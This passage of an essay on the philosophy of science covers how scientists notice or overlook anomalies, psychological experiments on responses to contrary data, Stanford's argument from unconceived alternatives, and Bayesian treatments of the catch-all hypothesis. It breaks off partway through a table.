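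Galileo had concluded that all bodies would fall at the same speed in a vacuum. Newton tested this with two equal wooden boxes hung on threads eleven feet long. He filled one with wood, put an equal weight of gold in the other, and watched them swing in step for a long time. He also tried silver, lead, glass, sand, salt, water and wheat. The Hungarian physicist Loránd Eötvös later showed that the accelerations of different materials differed by no more than a few parts in a billion.

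According to Lightman and Gingerich, physicists accepted the equality of inertial and gravitational mass as a given until Albert Einstein explained it with general relativity, in which gravity is a matter of geometry and the two masses have to be equal. They also say, however, that the equality perplexed Newton, and his experiments show at least that he did not think it had to hold. In 1911, four years before he completed general relativity, Einstein complained that the equality had not been given a place in the foundations of physics. He already had the theory's central idea, that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects, but he did not need the finished theory to see what was missing from Newton's. The equality helped him find the new theory, which fits Kuhn's order of anomaly first and new theory second.

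### The flatness problem

The last case comes from the Big Bang model, in which gravity slows the expansion of the universe. Lightman and Gingerich described the balance with a ratio:

> Ω = gravitational energy / kinetic energy of expansion

Cosmologists then generally ignored dark energy. Without it, the universe will eventually collapse if Ω is greater than 1 and expand forever if Ω is less than 1. If Ω is exactly 1, the universe is "flat", meaning that its geometry is Euclidean. Measurements in 1992 gave about 0.1, and cosmologists were sure that the true value lay between 0.1 and 10.

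That seems a wide range, but any difference from 1 grows as the universe expands. Brawer (1996), in *Inflationary Cosmology and the Horizon and Flatness Problems*, shows how to calculate backwards. The quantity |Ω − 1| / Ω, which measures the imbalance, grows in proportion to time while radiation dominates the universe, and then as the two-thirds power of time once matter dominates. If the imbalance is 1 today, which corresponds to an Ω of 0.5, it used to be much smaller:

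| Age of the universe | Imbalance |
|---|---|
| 13 billion years | 1 |
| 13,000 years | 10⁻⁴ |
| 1 second | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| 10⁻⁴³ seconds | 2 × 10⁻⁵⁹ |

At the earliest of these times, when physicists think the initial conditions were set, the two energies had to balance to about one part in 10⁵⁹. The Big Bang model allowed this balance but did not explain it.

The physicist Robert Dicke raised the puzzle in a public lecture in 1969. Stephen Hawking discussed it in 1974 but could suggest only that people would not exist to ask the question in a universe without such a balance. In 1979 Dicke and James Peebles described it more fully and wrote that an important piece of the picture might be missing. Brawer found fewer than six published discussions of the puzzle before 1981.

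In 1981 Alan Guth proposed inflation, a moment of extremely rapid early expansion that would have driven Ω, the ratio of the universe's density to the critical density, very close to 1 whatever its starting value. Guth still thought it necessary to add an appendix arguing that the flatness problem, why Ω is so close to 1, was real. By the early 1990s the problem was in introductory textbooks.

Brawer and Lightman asked 27 leading cosmologists about this between 1987 and 1990. Charles Misner remembered thinking about Dicke's puzzle for a few hours in 1969 and dismissing it. He took it seriously only after inflation had turned it into an ordinary physics problem, and said that inflation did not have to be right to have this effect. Steven Weinberg had taken it seriously long before inflation, but concluded that the universe was probably exactly flat and saw no need for new physics. Brawer warned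 that later views may have coloured such memories, but publications from 1969 to 1979 show that a few people recognised the problem without a rival theory.

### Brawer's criticism

Lightman and Gingerich gave three reasons for retrorecognition: some anomalies are hard to spot, people ignore problems they don't know how to solve, and science is conservative. They also drew on the psychologist Leon Festinger's theory that people avoid information that conflicts with their beliefs. On this view, scientists can safely admit that a fact is anomalous once they have a new theory to explain it.

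Brawer called this explanation "too facile" for the flatness problem, and compared that problem with another puzzle about the Big Bang. Radiation from opposite sides of the sky has the same temperature to better than one part in ten thousand, but in the old model the regions that emitted it had never been in contact. This "horizon problem" had no accepted solution before inflation either. If cosmologists ignored the flatness problem to avoid discomfort, they should have ignored the horizon problem too, but many acknowledged it, and two influential textbooks described it.

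In Brawer's view, inflation changed what cosmologists counted as a scientific question, and inflation and the two problems each led cosmologists to take the other seriously. Guth was working on a problem about magnetic particles when his equations gave an exponential expansion. Because he had heard Dicke lecture on the flatness problem, he realised the same evening that the expansion would solve it. Andrei Linde recalled finding a similar expansion about three years before Guth's paper and dismissing it as "garbage", partly because he did not know that it could solve either problem. So knowing about an anomaly helped Guth to see the value of a new theory, which is the reverse of retrorecognition.

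Guth also found that particle physicists readily accepted flatness as a problem, while many astrophysicists did not. Particle physicists already worried about unexplained large numbers in their own theories. Both groups knew the same facts and had heard of the same new theory, so their disagreement must have come from different views about what needed explaining.

Nobody disputed, however, that a failed prediction Brawer mentions was a problem, although people differed over how serious it was. When astronomers believed that the Hubble constant was about ten times the value accepted today, they calculated that the universe was only half as old as the earth.

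### Whether flatness was ever an anomaly

Retrorecognition requires an anomaly to recognise, and some cosmologists denied that there was one. Margaret Geller told Brawer and Lightman that there is only one universe, so it makes no sense to ask how probable its density was beforehand.

Helbig (2011), in *Is there a flatness problem in classical cosmology?*, argues that in the standard equations every Big Bang universe containing matter begins with Ω arbitrarily close to 1. He compares being puzzled by this to watching a cannonball fall past the foot of the Leaning Tower of Pisa. An observer could calculate that the ball's speed must once have been extraordinarily close to zero, but this only means that somebody dropped it. *Horizon, homogeneity and flatness problems* (2016) makes the related objection that the flatness argument would work for any density astronomers might measure, since they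 could always choose a time early enough for Ω to be nearly 1.

These objections show that the figure of one part in 10⁵⁹ does not by itself measure how surprising the universe is. They leave open why Ω is anywhere near 1 after 13 billion years. Helbig treated that as a separate question and concluded that it posed no problem either. Holman (2018), in *How Problematic is the Near-Euclidean Spatial Geometry of the Large-Scale Universe?*, agreed that there is no fine-tuning problem of the usual kind, but thought that the smooth universes of the standard model are extremely improbable among all those that relativity allows.

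Measurements now put the total density, including dark energy, within about half a per cent of the flat value. Inflation had predicted this when most of the evidence pointed to an Ω of 0.2 or less. This successful prediction is a good reason to take inflation seriously, but it does not show that the older model had failed at anything. If Helbig is right, cosmologists in the 1980s mistook a harmless fact for an old anomaly because they found inflation attractive.

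### How far the five cases go

Lightman and Gingerich did not think that all anomalies go unrecognised at first. Their examples range from the planets' coincidence with the sun, which worried nobody, to a result from Ernest Rutherford's laboratory that physicists could recognise as a failed prediction before a new theory explained it. In 1909 Rutherford's colleagues found that alpha particles fired at thin metal sometimes bounced back. This should almost never have happened on the accepted model, which spread an atom's positive charge throughout its volume. Rutherford did not publish his own model, with the charge in a tiny nucleus, until 1911.

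The five cases can't show how common retrorecognition is, because Lightman and Gingerich chose them to illustrate it. They admitted that such anomalies are hard to document, since people seldom write about what they have not noticed. Their selection also leaves out coincidences that never led to a new theory. The astrophysicist Ed Turner told Brawer and Lightman that flatness had once seemed to him like the sun and moon looking the same size from the earth, which is probably an accident. Historians can't say how often scientists are wrong to take a coincidence as given unless they also count such accidents.

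For the masses, the continents and flatness, somebody thought the fact needed explaining before there was an accepted explanation. Newton and Dicke found their coincidences by examining something the accepted theory left open. Other scientists could do the same deliberately, by listing the values that a theory needs but does not explain. Most items on such a list would probably be harmless. The list would also include only the assumptions that people knew they were making, and Ptolemy's followers seldom mentioned theirs.

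## What experiments show about noticing anomalies

Historians can seldom tell whether a scientist of the past failed to notice an awkward fact or noticed it and thought it unimportant, but psychologists can ask people at the time. Suppose a baker believes that dough needs warmth to rise, but a bowl of it has risen in her cold cellar. She may walk past the bowl without noticing. She may notice the risen dough but explain it away by deciding that somebody must have lit a stove. Or she may investigate by leaving a thermometer and a second bowl in the cellar overnight. In all three cases she may still hold her theory the next morning, so measuring only her beliefs would not distinguish them.

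### Red spades and black hearts

Kuhn's evidence that people fail to see anomalies came partly from an experiment with playing cards, which he treated as a model of scientific discovery. Bruner and Postman (1949), in *On the Perception of Incongruity*, showed 28 students at Harvard and Radcliffe five cards each. They used a tachistoscope, a device that displays a picture for an exact fraction of a second. Between one and four of the five had the wrong colour, such as a red six of spades or a black four of hearts. Each card appeared three times for 10 milliseconds, then three times for 30, and so on up to a full second. The students reported what they saw after every exposure, and went on to the next card once they had given two correct answers in a row.

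On average, participants recognised normal cards at 28 milliseconds and altered cards at 114. They had recognised every normal card by 350 milliseconds, but only 89.7 per cent of the altered ones by 1,000. Kuhn wrote that people missed more than 10 per cent of the altered cards at forty times the average exposure they needed for normal cards. The actual multiple is about 36, so his summary is fair.

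All but one of the students sometimes mistook an altered card for an ordinary one, confidently calling a red six of spades, for example, either the six of spades or the six of hearts. Half of them saw red spades or clubs in a compromise colour, such as purple or "rusty black". The paint may explain some of these answers, because Bruner and Postman used poster paint that did not quite match the usual red, but only 15 per cent of the students gave compromise colours for normal red cards painted the same way. Sixteen students became thoroughly confused by at least one altered card, and one of them said after a 300-millisecond exposure, "I'm not even sure now what a spade looks like!"

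Some students sensed that something was wrong before they could say what it was. Six complained that the symbols were upside down. They were mistaking hearts for spades or spades for hearts, and because the two point in opposite directions, the symbols were indeed upside down for the suit they thought they saw. Four of them later identified the card, but the other two never did. In another six cases, a student persisted with a wrong answer for more than 50 exposures and never recognised the card.

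Experience with normal cards did not help. Students who had already seen one altered card, however, recognised the next at 230 milliseconds, compared with 360 for students whose very first card was an altered one. After two or three altered cards, the figure fell to 84. (Bruner and Postman must have calculated these averages differently from the overall figure of 114, because on these numbers even a student who saw four altered cards would average about 190.)

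The students already knew every suit and both colours, so they only had to combine two familiar things to recognise a red six of spades. But nobody could have explained Mercury's orbit by recombining familiar parts of Newton's theory. The experiment therefore tests how expectation affects what people see, not whether they miss facts because they lack a rival theory. The students also learned to expect altered cards by seeing them, which fits Kuhn's view that anomalies come first and new ideas follow.

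The students may not have been resisting anything. People might take longer to recognise altered cards simply because they have had less practice with them. FORRT's *On the Perception of Incongruity*, an entry in a database of repeated experiments, lists one attempt to repeat the study, by Horner and Tung in 2011, and records the outcome as mixed. Horner and Tung wrote that their findings did not fit an interpretation based on "resistance to incongruities".

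### Explaining a result away

Most contrary evidence in science does not disappear after a fraction of a second. Clark Chinn and William Brewer, who worked at the University of Illinois, wanted to know what people do with such evidence once they have it in front of them. Chinn and Brewer (1992), in *Psychological Responses to Anomalous Data*, listed seven responses and found historical examples of each:

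| Response | Accepts the data? | Changes the theory? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring | No | No | Old reports that hot water freezes faster than cold vanished from the scientific literature after the development of thermodynamics, until a Tanzanian school student rediscovered the effect |
| Rejecting | No | No | Robert Millikan and Felix Ehrenhaft disagreed about the charge on the electron, and each accused the other of mishandling the data |
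| Excluding | Yes, or undecided | No | Nineteenth-century theorists could treat Brownian motion as a problem for some other field |
| Holding in abeyance | Yes | Not yet | André-Marie Ampère left one of his own electrical experiments unexplained for over two years |
| Reinterpreting | Yes | No | Some scientists thought that the iridium in a layer of clay had seeped down from limestone, and had not come from a meteor |
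| Changing a minor part of the theory | Yes | Slightly | One of Galileo's opponents saw mountains on the moon, but supposed that a clear crystal sphere enclosed them and kept the moon perfectly round |
| Changing the theory | Yes | Yes | Chemists gave up phlogiston for Lavoisier's oxygen |

In *An Empirical-Test of a Taxonomy of Responses to Anomalous Data in Science*, Chinn and Brewer (1998) later added an eighth response, uncertainty about whether the data are valid.

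Most of these responses explain an anomaly away or put it off. Only ignoring an anomaly could include failing to notice it, and the hot water example shows how hard it is to establish that this happened. Physicists may have overlooked the old reports, never read them, or read them and thought them too silly to mention.

In 1992 Chinn and Brewer tried out the list on 54 undergraduates, who read that a meteor had caused the mass extinction at the end of the Cretaceous period, when the dinosaurs died out. Some read five pages with many kinds of evidence, and the others read only about the iridium. They all then read a piece of contrary evidence. In one version, a scientist had concluded from a small laboratory model that the dust from a meteor would have blocked all sunlight for 18 months and killed everything on earth. Since some life survived, the scientist argued, there could have been no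 meteor. The students then read a rival theory, that volcanoes had caused the extinction, followed by more evidence against the meteor. Their responses to the two pieces of contrary evidence were:

| Response | Students who had read extensive evidence | Students who had read only about iridium |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected the data | 27 (57%) | 25 (54%) |
| Changed theory | 11 (23%) | 18 (39%) |
| Reinterpreted the data | 6 (13%) | 2 (4%) |
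| Held the data in abeyance | 3 (6%) | 1 (2%) |
| Ignored or excluded the data | 0 | 0 |

The students had to read the evidence and say how far they believed it, so it means little that nobody ignored the data. Rejecting the evidence was not foolish either. One student made the good point that the earth was too big and too different for "some small rock in a laboratory" to represent it. By the end, the students who had read extensive evidence still clearly preferred the meteor theory, while the others preferred the volcano theory, which is roughly how sensible people ought to differ if they have seen different amounts of evidence.

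The students' responses in a second experiment are harder to excuse. Chinn and Brewer (1993), in *Factors that Influence How People Respond to Anomalous Data*, gave 64 other undergraduates the case for the meteor and then evidence that the clay containing the iridium had taken 10,000 years to settle. Dust from a meteor should have settled within a few months or years. Some students read a weak version of the evidence, in which two scientists had examined one site. Others read a stronger version, written to answer the objections of earlier students, in which scientists all over the world had reached the same conclusion by two independent methods. On average, the students rated the two versions about equally believable, at 5.4 and 5.6 out of 10. Sixteen students rejected the stronger evidence, seven of them by criticising one line of research and ignoring the other.

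Chinn and Brewer (2001) proposed in *Models of data* that people judge a result by trying to think of something else that could have caused it. If so, someone who can imagine many possible faults in an experiment will find it easier to explain away its result and keep a theory it contradicts. Scientists should be especially good at this, since they know how many things can go wrong in an experiment.

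### What scientists do with unexpected results

Brewer and Chinn acknowledged in *Scientists' Responses to Anomalous Data* (1994) that much of the research in this area used undergraduates and children. They mentioned one exception, the work of the psychologist Kevin Dunbar, who sat in on and recorded the weekly meetings of leading molecular biology laboratories at an American university.

Fugelsang, Dunbar and colleagues (2004), in *Theory and Data Interactions of the Scientific Mind*, analysed 12 of these meetings, four from each of three laboratories. The biologists discussed 417 results from 165 experiments, and 223 (53 per cent) were not what they had predicted. They first blamed the method for 196 of these, suggesting, for example, that they had incubated something at the wrong temperature. They offered a theoretical explanation for only 27.

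But they followed up 154 of the unexpected results with further experiments, and got the same result again in 84 cases. They explained 51 of these by theory and 33 by method, so the share of theoretical explanations rose from 12 per cent to 61 per cent once a result had recurred.

At first, the biologists were even more inclined than the Illinois students to blame the data. They blamed the method for 88 per cent of the unexpected results, while the students rejected the contrary data in 56 per cent of their responses. The comparison is rough because the two studies classified responses differently. Unlike the students, however, the biologists could repeat their experiments. Nearly half of the results they followed up did not recur, so they had good reason to suspect the method first. This supports Mayo's account of normal science, in which scientists check for ordinary mistakes before they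 blame a theory.

The theories in question were mostly about particular mechanisms, such as how HIV inserts itself into a host cell's DNA. Kuhn would have counted a change in such a theory as ordinary puzzle-solving. The meetings show that biologists readily revise small theories when an unexpected result keeps recurring, but not how they would treat evidence against the foundations of molecular biology.

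Fugelsang, Dunbar and their colleagues also studied repetition in an experiment with 32 volunteers, who judged whether a red pill made patients happy. The volunteers read either that the pill affected brain chemicals linked to happiness, that it only stopped bacteria from growing and had no link to mood, or that nobody knew how it worked. They then saw the results for 40 patients, one at a time. When they thought the pill acted only on bacteria, they discounted strong evidence that it worked, but less so as they saw more patients. When they expected the pill to work, they needed to see only a few patients to accept that it had little effect. If they had simply been protecting the theory they were given, they would have resisted these disappointing results too.

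In *Puzzles and Peculiarities*, Trickett, Schunn and Trafton watched scientists at an earlier stage, as they looked through their own data before presenting it to anyone. They filmed 53 minutes of two astronomers studying images of a ring-shaped galaxy, and 15 minutes of a physicist checking a computer model of a laser hitting a pellet. The astronomers remarked on 27 features of their images, nine of them anomalous, or about one anomaly every six minutes. The physicist remarked on nine features, four of them anomalous. Each anomaly drew more than four times as many further comments as an expected feature did in the astronomers' session, and more than three times as many in the physicist's.

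Trickett, Trafton and colleagues, in *That's Odd! How Scientists Respond to Anomalous Data*, looked at what the same three scientists said immediately after noticing a feature. They were much more likely to suggest an explanation for an anomaly than for an expected feature. The astronomers then usually looked for evidence in the image itself and compared the odd feature with its neighbours. None of the three compared an anomaly with their wider theoretical knowledge at that point. They needed to know what to expect to find a feature odd, but they apparently did not need a rival theory.

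The study covered only three scientists, and its method probably exaggerates how much more attention they paid to anomalies. The researchers could class a feature as anomalous because a scientist had called it odd or asked a question about it, and scientists will naturally say more about features they have already questioned.

A more serious limitation of the studies of the biologists and the astronomers is that the researchers could count only what the scientists mentioned, so the figures leave out anything that everybody overlooked. A film of a follower of Ptolemy at work would probably have shown him worrying about errors in the position of Mars and saying nothing about the coincidence between the outer planets and the sun. Bruner and Postman could count missed anomalies because they had painted the cards themselves. Nobody can count the anomalies a scientist misses in his own data without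 already knowing what is there to find.

These studies are therefore good evidence that scientists notice many failed predictions and investigate most of them, but they don't show how many anomalies scientists miss.

### Whether it helps to have a rival theory

In several experiments, only some participants received a rival theory. This tests more directly whether a rival matters, but the experiments all measured what participants believed, not what they noticed.

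In their 1993 experiment, Chinn and Brewer told only some of the students about the rival volcano theory before presenting the evidence about the clay. Knowing about the rival made no detectable difference to how much belief in the meteor theory fell, which was 0.97 points out of 10 among students who had been told and 0.72 among the rest. Chinn and Brewer were surprised. They suggested that undergraduates have no pressing need for a theory of extinctions, whereas people who do need a theory may keep it until they have another. This explanation fits Kuhn's view that scientists cannot do research without a paradigm, but Chinn and Brewer thought of it only after seeing the result.

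The students' beliefs mattered much more than which theories they had heard of. Ten students already preferred the volcanoes when they read the new evidence, and six of them accepted both that it was valid and that it counted against the meteor. Only four of the 32 firm believers in the meteor did. This doesn't prove that accepting a rival helps people see the force of an anomaly, because the students chose which theory to prefer. Those who preferred the volcanoes may have been less impressed by the meteor theory from the start.

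Later experiments found that a rival theory had more effect. In *Anomalous Evidence, Confidence Change, and Theory Change*, Hemmerich, Van Voorhis and Wiley (2015) reported that people lost more confidence in their theory when they were also given an alternative that explained the contrary evidence. People also lost more confidence, and more of them changed theories, when the evidence was of several different kinds than when similar findings were repeated. Even those who kept their theory became less sure of it as the anomalies accumulated, which supports the view that people can doubt a theory well before they give it up.

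The closest thing to a test of the recognition claim comes from research with young children. *The Role of Alternative Theories and Anomalous Evidence* (2021) describes an experiment with 96 five-year-olds, who tend to think that heavy things sink and light things float. Halfway through, children who had heard a different theory of floating were more likely to have revised their belief than children who had only seen objects that contradicted it. The groups then swapped, so all the children eventually received both the theory and the anomalies. Those who had heard the theory first were still more likely to have changed their minds.

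Trust in the experimenter could explain the half-way result, since children often believe what adults tell them. It explains the final result less well, because by then both groups had heard the same theory. The anomalies may have meant more to children who already had another way of understanding them, as Feyerabend would have expected. But the children who saw the anomalies first may have noticed that the objects behaved oddly without knowing how to explain it.

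People can also revise their beliefs in response to anomalies without being given a rival theory. In *Explaining increases belief revision in the face of many anomalies* (2012), participants studied examples of how students ranked across different courses, some of which conflicted with common statistical misconceptions. Increasing the number of conflicting examples did not change participants' beliefs unless the experimenters asked them to explain the rankings, and asking for explanations had no effect when conflicting examples were rare. The participants who changed their minds may have thought of a rival while explaining the examples. The result therefore suggests that people can sometimes produce a rival when asked for an explanation, but it doesn't show that they can revise their beliefs without one.

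None of these experiments compared how many anomalies people overlooked with and without a rival theory. An experimenter could do this by giving two groups of bakers the same kitchen notes, telling only one group about yeast, and asking both to list everything the warmth theory leaves unexplained. The recognition claim would hold for anything that only the bakers who knew about yeast listed.

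## How far to trust a theory when nobody has thought of a rival

If scientists give up a theory only when another can replace it, a theory may last because it is right, or merely because nobody has had a better idea. Suppose the bakers have believed for a century that warmth makes dough rise, and nobody has proposed another explanation. That may be because no other explanation would work, or because bakers start work at three in the morning and seldom have time to look for one.

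The philosopher Kyle Stanford developed this worry into an argument about present-day science in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006). He concluded that people should use the most successful theories about things far removed from ordinary perception, such as the smallest particles, without believing that they are true.

### Unconceived alternatives

Scientists often support a theory by ruling out its competitors. A mechanic who has checked the battery and the fuel may conclude in the same way that the fault is in the starter motor. This is reliable only if the mechanic knows about every part that could have failed, and Stanford thought that scientists are seldom in that position. An unconceived alternative is a theory that would fit the evidence as well as the accepted one but that nobody has yet thought of. As Novick and Scholl, in *Presume It Not*, set it out, the argument runs roughly like this:

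1. Scientists often accept theories about remote matters by eliminating the competitors.
2. Elimination is reliable only if they have considered all the serious competitors.
3. In the past they repeatedly failed to do so. The evidence they had supported some other theory about equally well, but nobody thought of it until later.
4. Scientists today are no better at thinking of alternatives.
5. So there are probably unconceived alternatives to today's theories of remote matters, and people should not believe those theories.

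According to an older argument, today's theories are probably false because most past theories were. One reply is that today's theories predict far more, and far more exactly. Stanford (2015), in *Unconceived alternatives and conservatism in science*, explains that this reply does not work against his own argument, which is about theorists. There is little reason to think that human imagination has improved since 1850, even though theories have improved enormously.

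One of Stanford's historical cases is pangenesis, the theory of heredity that Charles Darwin published in 1868. Darwin supposed that every cell in the body throws off tiny particles called gemmules, which multiply, collect in the reproductive organs and direct the growth of the offspring. The theory explained why children resemble their parents, why some traits skip a generation (gemmules could lie dormant) and why some animals regrow lost limbs. It also explained how offspring could inherit features their parents had acquired during life, which Darwin believed they did.

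In pangenesis, the parent's body produces the child's features, using material from every part of it. Modern genetics instead explains the resemblance by hereditary material that parent and child share. Darwin never thought of this kind of explanation, and he did not grasp it even when his cousin Francis Galton presented one. He told a friend that if pangenesis was "now stillborn", somebody else would propose it again.

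Novick and Scholl accept this account of Darwin but deny that other biologists made the same mistake. The critic George Henry Lewes, who admired Darwin's theory of natural selection, granted that pangenesis tied many facts together but objected that nobody had shown that gemmules existed. The Italian botanist Federico Delpino put the existence of gemmules at the top of his list of the theory's unknowns. Novick and Scholl think biologists have long refused to accept a cause just because it would explain a lot, and want separate evidence that it exists and can produce the effect. Geneticists later supplied such evidence when they traced hereditary differences to chromosomes and then to nucleic acids.

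So Lewes and Delpino could judge how far to trust pangenesis without having a rival to it. They asked which of its assumptions had any support apart from the facts it was meant to explain, and found that hardly any did. People can ask the same question about any theory. Independent support is harder to find in physics, where nobody can isolate a single quark to examine it, and Novick and Scholl defend their conclusion only for biology.

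### Whether scientists have become better at finding alternatives

In 2008 the philosophers Peter Godfrey-Smith and Patrick Forber replied that Stanford's evidence concerns individuals. Even if no scientist today is more imaginative than Darwin, there are far more scientists than in his day and they hear about each other's ideas much sooner, so a large community may find alternatives that no single member would.

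Stanford answered that a better search would be enough only if it had found nearly all the serious alternatives. He also argued that the search has become worse. Until the mid-nineteenth century, most researchers were amateurs who had their own money and could pursue whatever ideas they liked. The professionals who replaced them depended on the good opinion of their colleagues. After the Second World War, they also had to persuade a panel of those colleagues to pay for each project in advance, and many projects grew so large that junior researchers had little say in them.

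Some of his evidence comes from American biomedical research. The median age at which a researcher with a PhD first won a main grant from the National Institutes of Health rose from 36 in 1980 to 42 in 2002. Researchers under 40 received more than half of the competitive awards in 1980 but less than 17 per cent in 2003. At one cancer centre in Texas, 31 per cent of graduate students and postdoctoral researchers said they had felt pressure to prove a mentor's hypothesis when their data did not support it. In another study, reviewers rated invented papers on conventional treatments above those on unorthodox treatments, although the evidence was equally strong.

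These figures are good evidence that unorthodox ideas face obstacles, but they don't show how many rival theories scientists thought of in 1850 or in 2000, which is what the two sides disagree about. Stanford admits that it is hard to weigh the obstacles against the growth in the number of scientists, though he still concludes that today's communities are more vulnerable than earlier ones. The safer conclusion is that having more scientists guarantees little, because they may all have learned to ignore the same possibility. Stanford also cites computer models by Kevin Zollman in which communities that share more information agree sooner but are more likely to settle on a mistake.

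### Differences between fields, and the parts of theories that survive

The record may also differ from one field to another. Ruhmkorff, in *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem*, denies that history provides evidence of unconceived alternatives in particular fields. He thinks people who believe current theories still need evidence that no plausible alternatives remain, but that they may eventually get it. Stanford accepts that there might be special reasons to exempt a particular theory. So the two disagree about where to start, and it would be sensible to start by looking at how often scientists in the theory's field have been surprised.

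Frost-Arnold's *Should a Historically Motivated Anti-Realist Be a Stanfordite?* makes nearly the opposite complaint, that Stanford's doubts are too narrow. For many discarded theories, scientists had already thought of an alternative, or had not relied on eliminating alternatives at all. Ptolemaic astronomers, for example, already had Aristarchus's proposal but lacked a good reason to take it seriously, and a better imagination would not have given them one.

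Other philosophers reply that a false theory is seldom false in every part. Cordero (2024), in *Realism, scientific creativity, and theory justification*, points out that equations from classical mechanics survive as special cases in quantum mechanics, and takes a theory's success as a sign that at least some of its ideas are true. Stanford answers that people can identify those ideas only afterwards. Darwin, for example, would hardly have known to keep the idea that children resemble their parents because something material passes between them, but drop the idea that this material comes from every cell of the body. Stanford's answer seems right about a theory's deepest ideas. It is less convincing about equations tested many times within a known range, because any successor will have to give nearly the same results there.

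Muntean (2022), in *Thinning the Jungle of "Unconceived Alternatives"*, argues that there are fewer alternatives than Stanford supposes, because a serious one has to be consistent with other theories. This requirement excludes a great many alternatives, but as Feyerabend's example of falling bodies shows, it can also exclude a better theory.

### The catch-all hypothesis

How much should the possibility of an unknown rival lower anyone's confidence? Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives an exact answer to anyone who can supply the numbers. Write T for the accepted theory, E for some new data, and C for the hypothesis that some other theory is true, which the philosopher Abner Shimony called the catch-all hypothesis. Then

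> P(T, given E) = P(T) × P(E, given T) / [P(T) × P(E, given T) + P(C) × P(E, given C)]

Someone who does not allow for any other theory has set P(T) to 1 and P(C) to 0. The top and bottom of the fraction are then equal, so the theory's probability stays at 1 however badly it predicts, unless it makes the data impossible. A goodness-of-fit test could still show that the theory fits the data poorly, but the theorem has no other hypothesis to which it can shift the probability.

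Now suppose that people give the catch-all a probability of 0.05 before they see the data, and that the data had only a one in a million chance if the accepted theory is true. If the catch-all gives the data a chance of one in a thousand, the accepted theory's new probability is

> (0.95 × 0.000001) / (0.95 × 0.000001 + 0.05 × 0.001) ≈ 0.019

or about 2 per cent. Other figures for the catch-all give very different results:

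| Chance of the data under the catch-all | New probability of the accepted theory |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 16% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 66% |
| 1 in a million | 95% |
| 1 in ten million | 99.5% |

The starting probability of the catch-all matters less. Shimony thought it should be fairly high, because scientists have often chosen between theories when nobody had thought of the right one. But raising it from 0.05 to 0.5 changes the top figure in the table only to 0.1 per cent and the bottom one to 91 per cent.

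A theory can survive data to which it gave a one in a million chance. When a fair coin is tossed 20 times, for example, every possible sequence has about that chance. Whether the result counts against the coin's fairness depends on what an unfair coin would do. Suppose an unfair coin is equally likely to have any degree of bias. It would give 20 heads about one time in 21, so a run of 20 heads is excellent evidence of bias. It would give a particular jumbled sequence with ten heads only about one time in four million, so that sequence slightly favours the fair coin.

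People can do this calculation for a coin because it can be biased only towards heads or towards tails. For a scientific theory, they would have to list every other possible theory, work out how probable each one makes the data, and average the results, weighted by each theory's plausibility. In a discussion published in 1962 and excerpted in *The "catch-all" factor* (2015), the statistician George Barnard objected that nobody can ever list all the hypotheses that might explain some data. The philosopher Wesley Salmon, in *Rationality and Objectivity in Science or Tom Kuhn Meets Tom Bayes*, called the probability of the data under the catch-all "totally intractable". He thought estimating it would require guessing the future history of science.

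In the bakers' case, the catch-all includes yeast, which makes risen dough in a cellar quite likely, and many silly theories that make it unlikely. A baker who has never heard of yeast can't know how much weight to give it. Doctors are in a similar position when a patient's symptoms might come from an unknown disease. Once researchers discover the disease, doctors can take it out of the catch-all and consider it separately, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inductive Logic* describes. Until then, they can't say how well it would explain the symptoms.

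People can still use their judgment to put numbers on the catch-all. *A Bayesian Model of Credence in Low Energy Supersymmetry* (2024) does this for supersymmetry, a theory in which every known particle has an undiscovered partner. For each piece of evidence that supersymmetry or a related theory could explain, the model includes the hypothesis that some other viable theory explains it. This makes the evidence likely under the catch-all by definition, so the difficulty becomes judging how probable it is that such a theory exists.

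It can also help to write down a small part of the catch-all, as cosmologists did when they fitted a model with changing dark energy. One part that predicts the data much better than the accepted theory may be enough to show that the theory is in trouble. But if every alternative that people have written down does badly, the theory may still have a better competitor that they have missed.

### Salmon's proposal

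Salmon's own solution was to stop asking how probable a single theory is and to compare only the theories that people have. For two theories T₁ and T₂,

> P(T₁, given E) / P(T₂, given E) = [P(T₁) / P(T₂)] × [P(E, given T₁) / P(E, given T₂)]

The catch-all does not appear in this equation because it changes both theories' probabilities by the same factor. Salmon thought Kuhn was right that scientists in mature sciences always choose between available theories, and that this equation described how to make that choice.

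Even the probability of the data under a known theory may be unclear. If the earth goes round the sun, the stars should seem to shift during the year, but astronomers in Copernicus's time saw no shift. His followers could assume that the stars were immensely far away, which made it likely that no shift would be seen. Salmon would allow this assumption, but they would have to include it when comparing the theories, and such distances seemed implausible at the time.

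Like Laudan's rule, the proposal ranks theories but does not show whether any of them is good. Suppose two theories each start with a probability of 0.475 and the catch-all with 0.05. The data have a chance of one in a million under the first theory, one in ten million under the second and one in a thousand under the catch-all. Given the data, the first theory is ten times as probable as the second, but its own probability is less than 1 per cent.

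Salmon himself gave a historical example of this. David Brewster could not see how either the wave theory or the particle theory of light would explain why a gas absorbs light of one precise colour but lets through light of almost the same colour. Salmon wrote that, with hindsight, the catch-all "was looking very strong at this point", because the explanation eventually required quantum theory. Physicists could have used his equation to decide which of the two theories to prefer, but not to work out that they should expect a third. Brewster could already see at the time that both theories had failed to explain the absorption.

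### When a failed search supports a theory

In *The No Alternatives Argument*, Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014) proved that, under certain conditions, an unsuccessful search for rivals is also a reason to trust a theory. They wanted to understand why physicists trust theories such as string theory, whose characteristic predictions are far beyond what any experiment can test.

The argument concerns whether a theory is empirically adequate, meaning consistent with all past and future observations. It does not concern whether the theory is true, since anyone can invent endless alternatives that make identical predictions. Changing the value of one number does not create a new theory either. The proof requires that people are not certain that there are infinitely many alternatives, and that five conditions hold:

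1. The failure to find an alternative bears on the theory only through what it suggests about how many alternatives exist.
2. The difficulty of the problem is independent of the number of alternatives.
3. A larger number of alternatives never makes failure more likely, and greater difficulty never makes it less likely.
4. A larger number of alternatives never makes it more likely that the theory is adequate.
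5. For at least two numbers that people consider possible, the smaller makes both failure and the theory's adequacy more likely.

If so, failing to find an alternative raises the probability that the theory is adequate. The amount depends on the search. Suppose the bakers now accept yeast and look for another explanation of rising dough. They think it equally likely that there are no alternatives, in which case the yeast theory has a 90 per cent chance of being adequate, or many, in which case it has a 10 per cent chance. That makes 50 per cent overall. If there are alternatives, the bakers have a 90 per cent chance of finding one if the problem is easy and a 10 per cent chance if it is hard. Then they search and find nothing:

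| What the bakers know about the problem | Probability that the yeast theory is adequate |
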